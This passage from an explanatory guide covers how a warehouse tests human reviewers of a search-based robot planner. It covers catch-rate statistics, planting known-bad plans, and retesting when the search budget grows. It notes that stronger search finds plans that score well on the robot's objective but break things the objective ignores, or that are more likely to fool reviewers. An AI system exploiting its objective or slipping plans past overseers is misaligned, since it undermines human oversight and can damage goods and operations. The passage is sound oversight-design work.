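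Doubling the reviewers' work by adding 60 random plans a day would catch almost no additional bad plans, because a bad one would appear in the sample only about once every 17 days. Random review is still worth doing for measurement, and a handful of plans a day is enough to start with.

The 60% catch rate is also optimistic. At the 39% that Dissanayake and colleagues measured for hidden defects, reviewers would catch 1.2 bad plans a day. At the 13.6% from Anthropic's test, they would catch 0.4. A single reviewer handling all 60 flagged plans would also go past 50 prompts, the point after which Anthropic's testers caught only about one danger in 20. Reviewing a plan differs from clicking through commands, but splitting the 60 plans among three people would be a simple precaution.

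### Testing with planted bad plans

The warehouse can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting plans that it knows to be bad. It can't calculate the rate from their approvals, because it doesn't know how many of the approved plans were bad.

The best source of plans for testing reviewers is the planner. Engineers run the search in a simulator, carry out the plans with the highest predicted scores, and keep the ones that fail. They also add plans that succeed by the robot's objective but break something the objective ignores. Plans that engineers invent are usually too obviously bad, so a high catch rate on them would be misleading.

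Engineers should mix planted plans in with the real ones, with the same review package and time pressure. The software must prevent the robot from carrying out a planted plan, even if the reviewer approves it. Anthropic's test changed only the text of the prompt, so approving it never ran the dangerous command. Engineers should also plant some plans that are strange but good. Otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything unusual would get a perfect score, and the warehouse would lose the discoveries that justify searching.

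Reviewers should see their results after a test. After participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment saw how their first three solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the rise, because the experiment had no group without feedback. Since the effect of a visible failure seemed to fade within one task, a few planted plans every week are probably better than one large test each year.

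Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers catch 18 of 30 planted plans, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 77%, at 95% confidence. Even reviewers who catch all 300 plans in a test could still miss about 1% of bad plans, because with that miss rate they would have about a 5% chance of catching all 300 (0.99^300 = 0.049). In general, if reviewers miss none of n planted plans, the upper limit on their miss rate is roughly 3/n.

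The same rule applies to the random sample of unflagged plans. Finding no bad plans in a sample of 300 would still be consistent with a bad-plan rate as high as 1%, or 19 a day, which is ten times the rate in the example. To support a claim that the rate is no higher than 0.1%, the warehouse needs about 3,000 clean plans, which takes 150 days at 20 a day. If the people checking them notice only 60% of bad plans, it needs about 5,000. Inspecting the delivered boxes is a better way to check this sample, because a broken glass is much easier to recognise than a plan that will break one.

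These limits assume that the trials are independent and resemble the plans the robot will produce. Three hundred trials that are all variations on a tipping carton would thoroughly test one kind of mistake but no others.

### Retesting when the search budget grows

For review, a robot with a larger search budget is a new system, even if the policy, world model and evaluator stay the same. Suppose the reviewed policy almost never takes a certain harmful action, but a search over 100 of its proposals chooses it about twice in a day's 2,000 plans. A search over 1,000 proposals could choose it about 20 times. The surprise trigger should flag all of these plans, but reviewers who catch 60% would let through eight a day instead of fewer than one. They would probably catch less than 60%, because the larger search would also find more strange but harmless plans, which would lengthen the review queue.

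Before raising the budget, engineers can run the new search alongside the old one for a few weeks without letting it control the robot. They count how many choices change, how many plans the triggers flag, and how many of the new choices fail in a simulator or with empty cartons. They then plant some of those failures among the reviewers' usual work. The old set of planted plans isn't enough, because the smaller search may never have found the plans that are now most likely to fool people.

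The software should enforce the approved search budget. Otherwise, a planner that uses all the time it has could search much further on a quiet night shift, or on faster computers, than it ever did in testing. A smaller budget also needs testing, as KataGo's losses showed. Until the test results are in, the robot keeps the budget its overseers reviewed.
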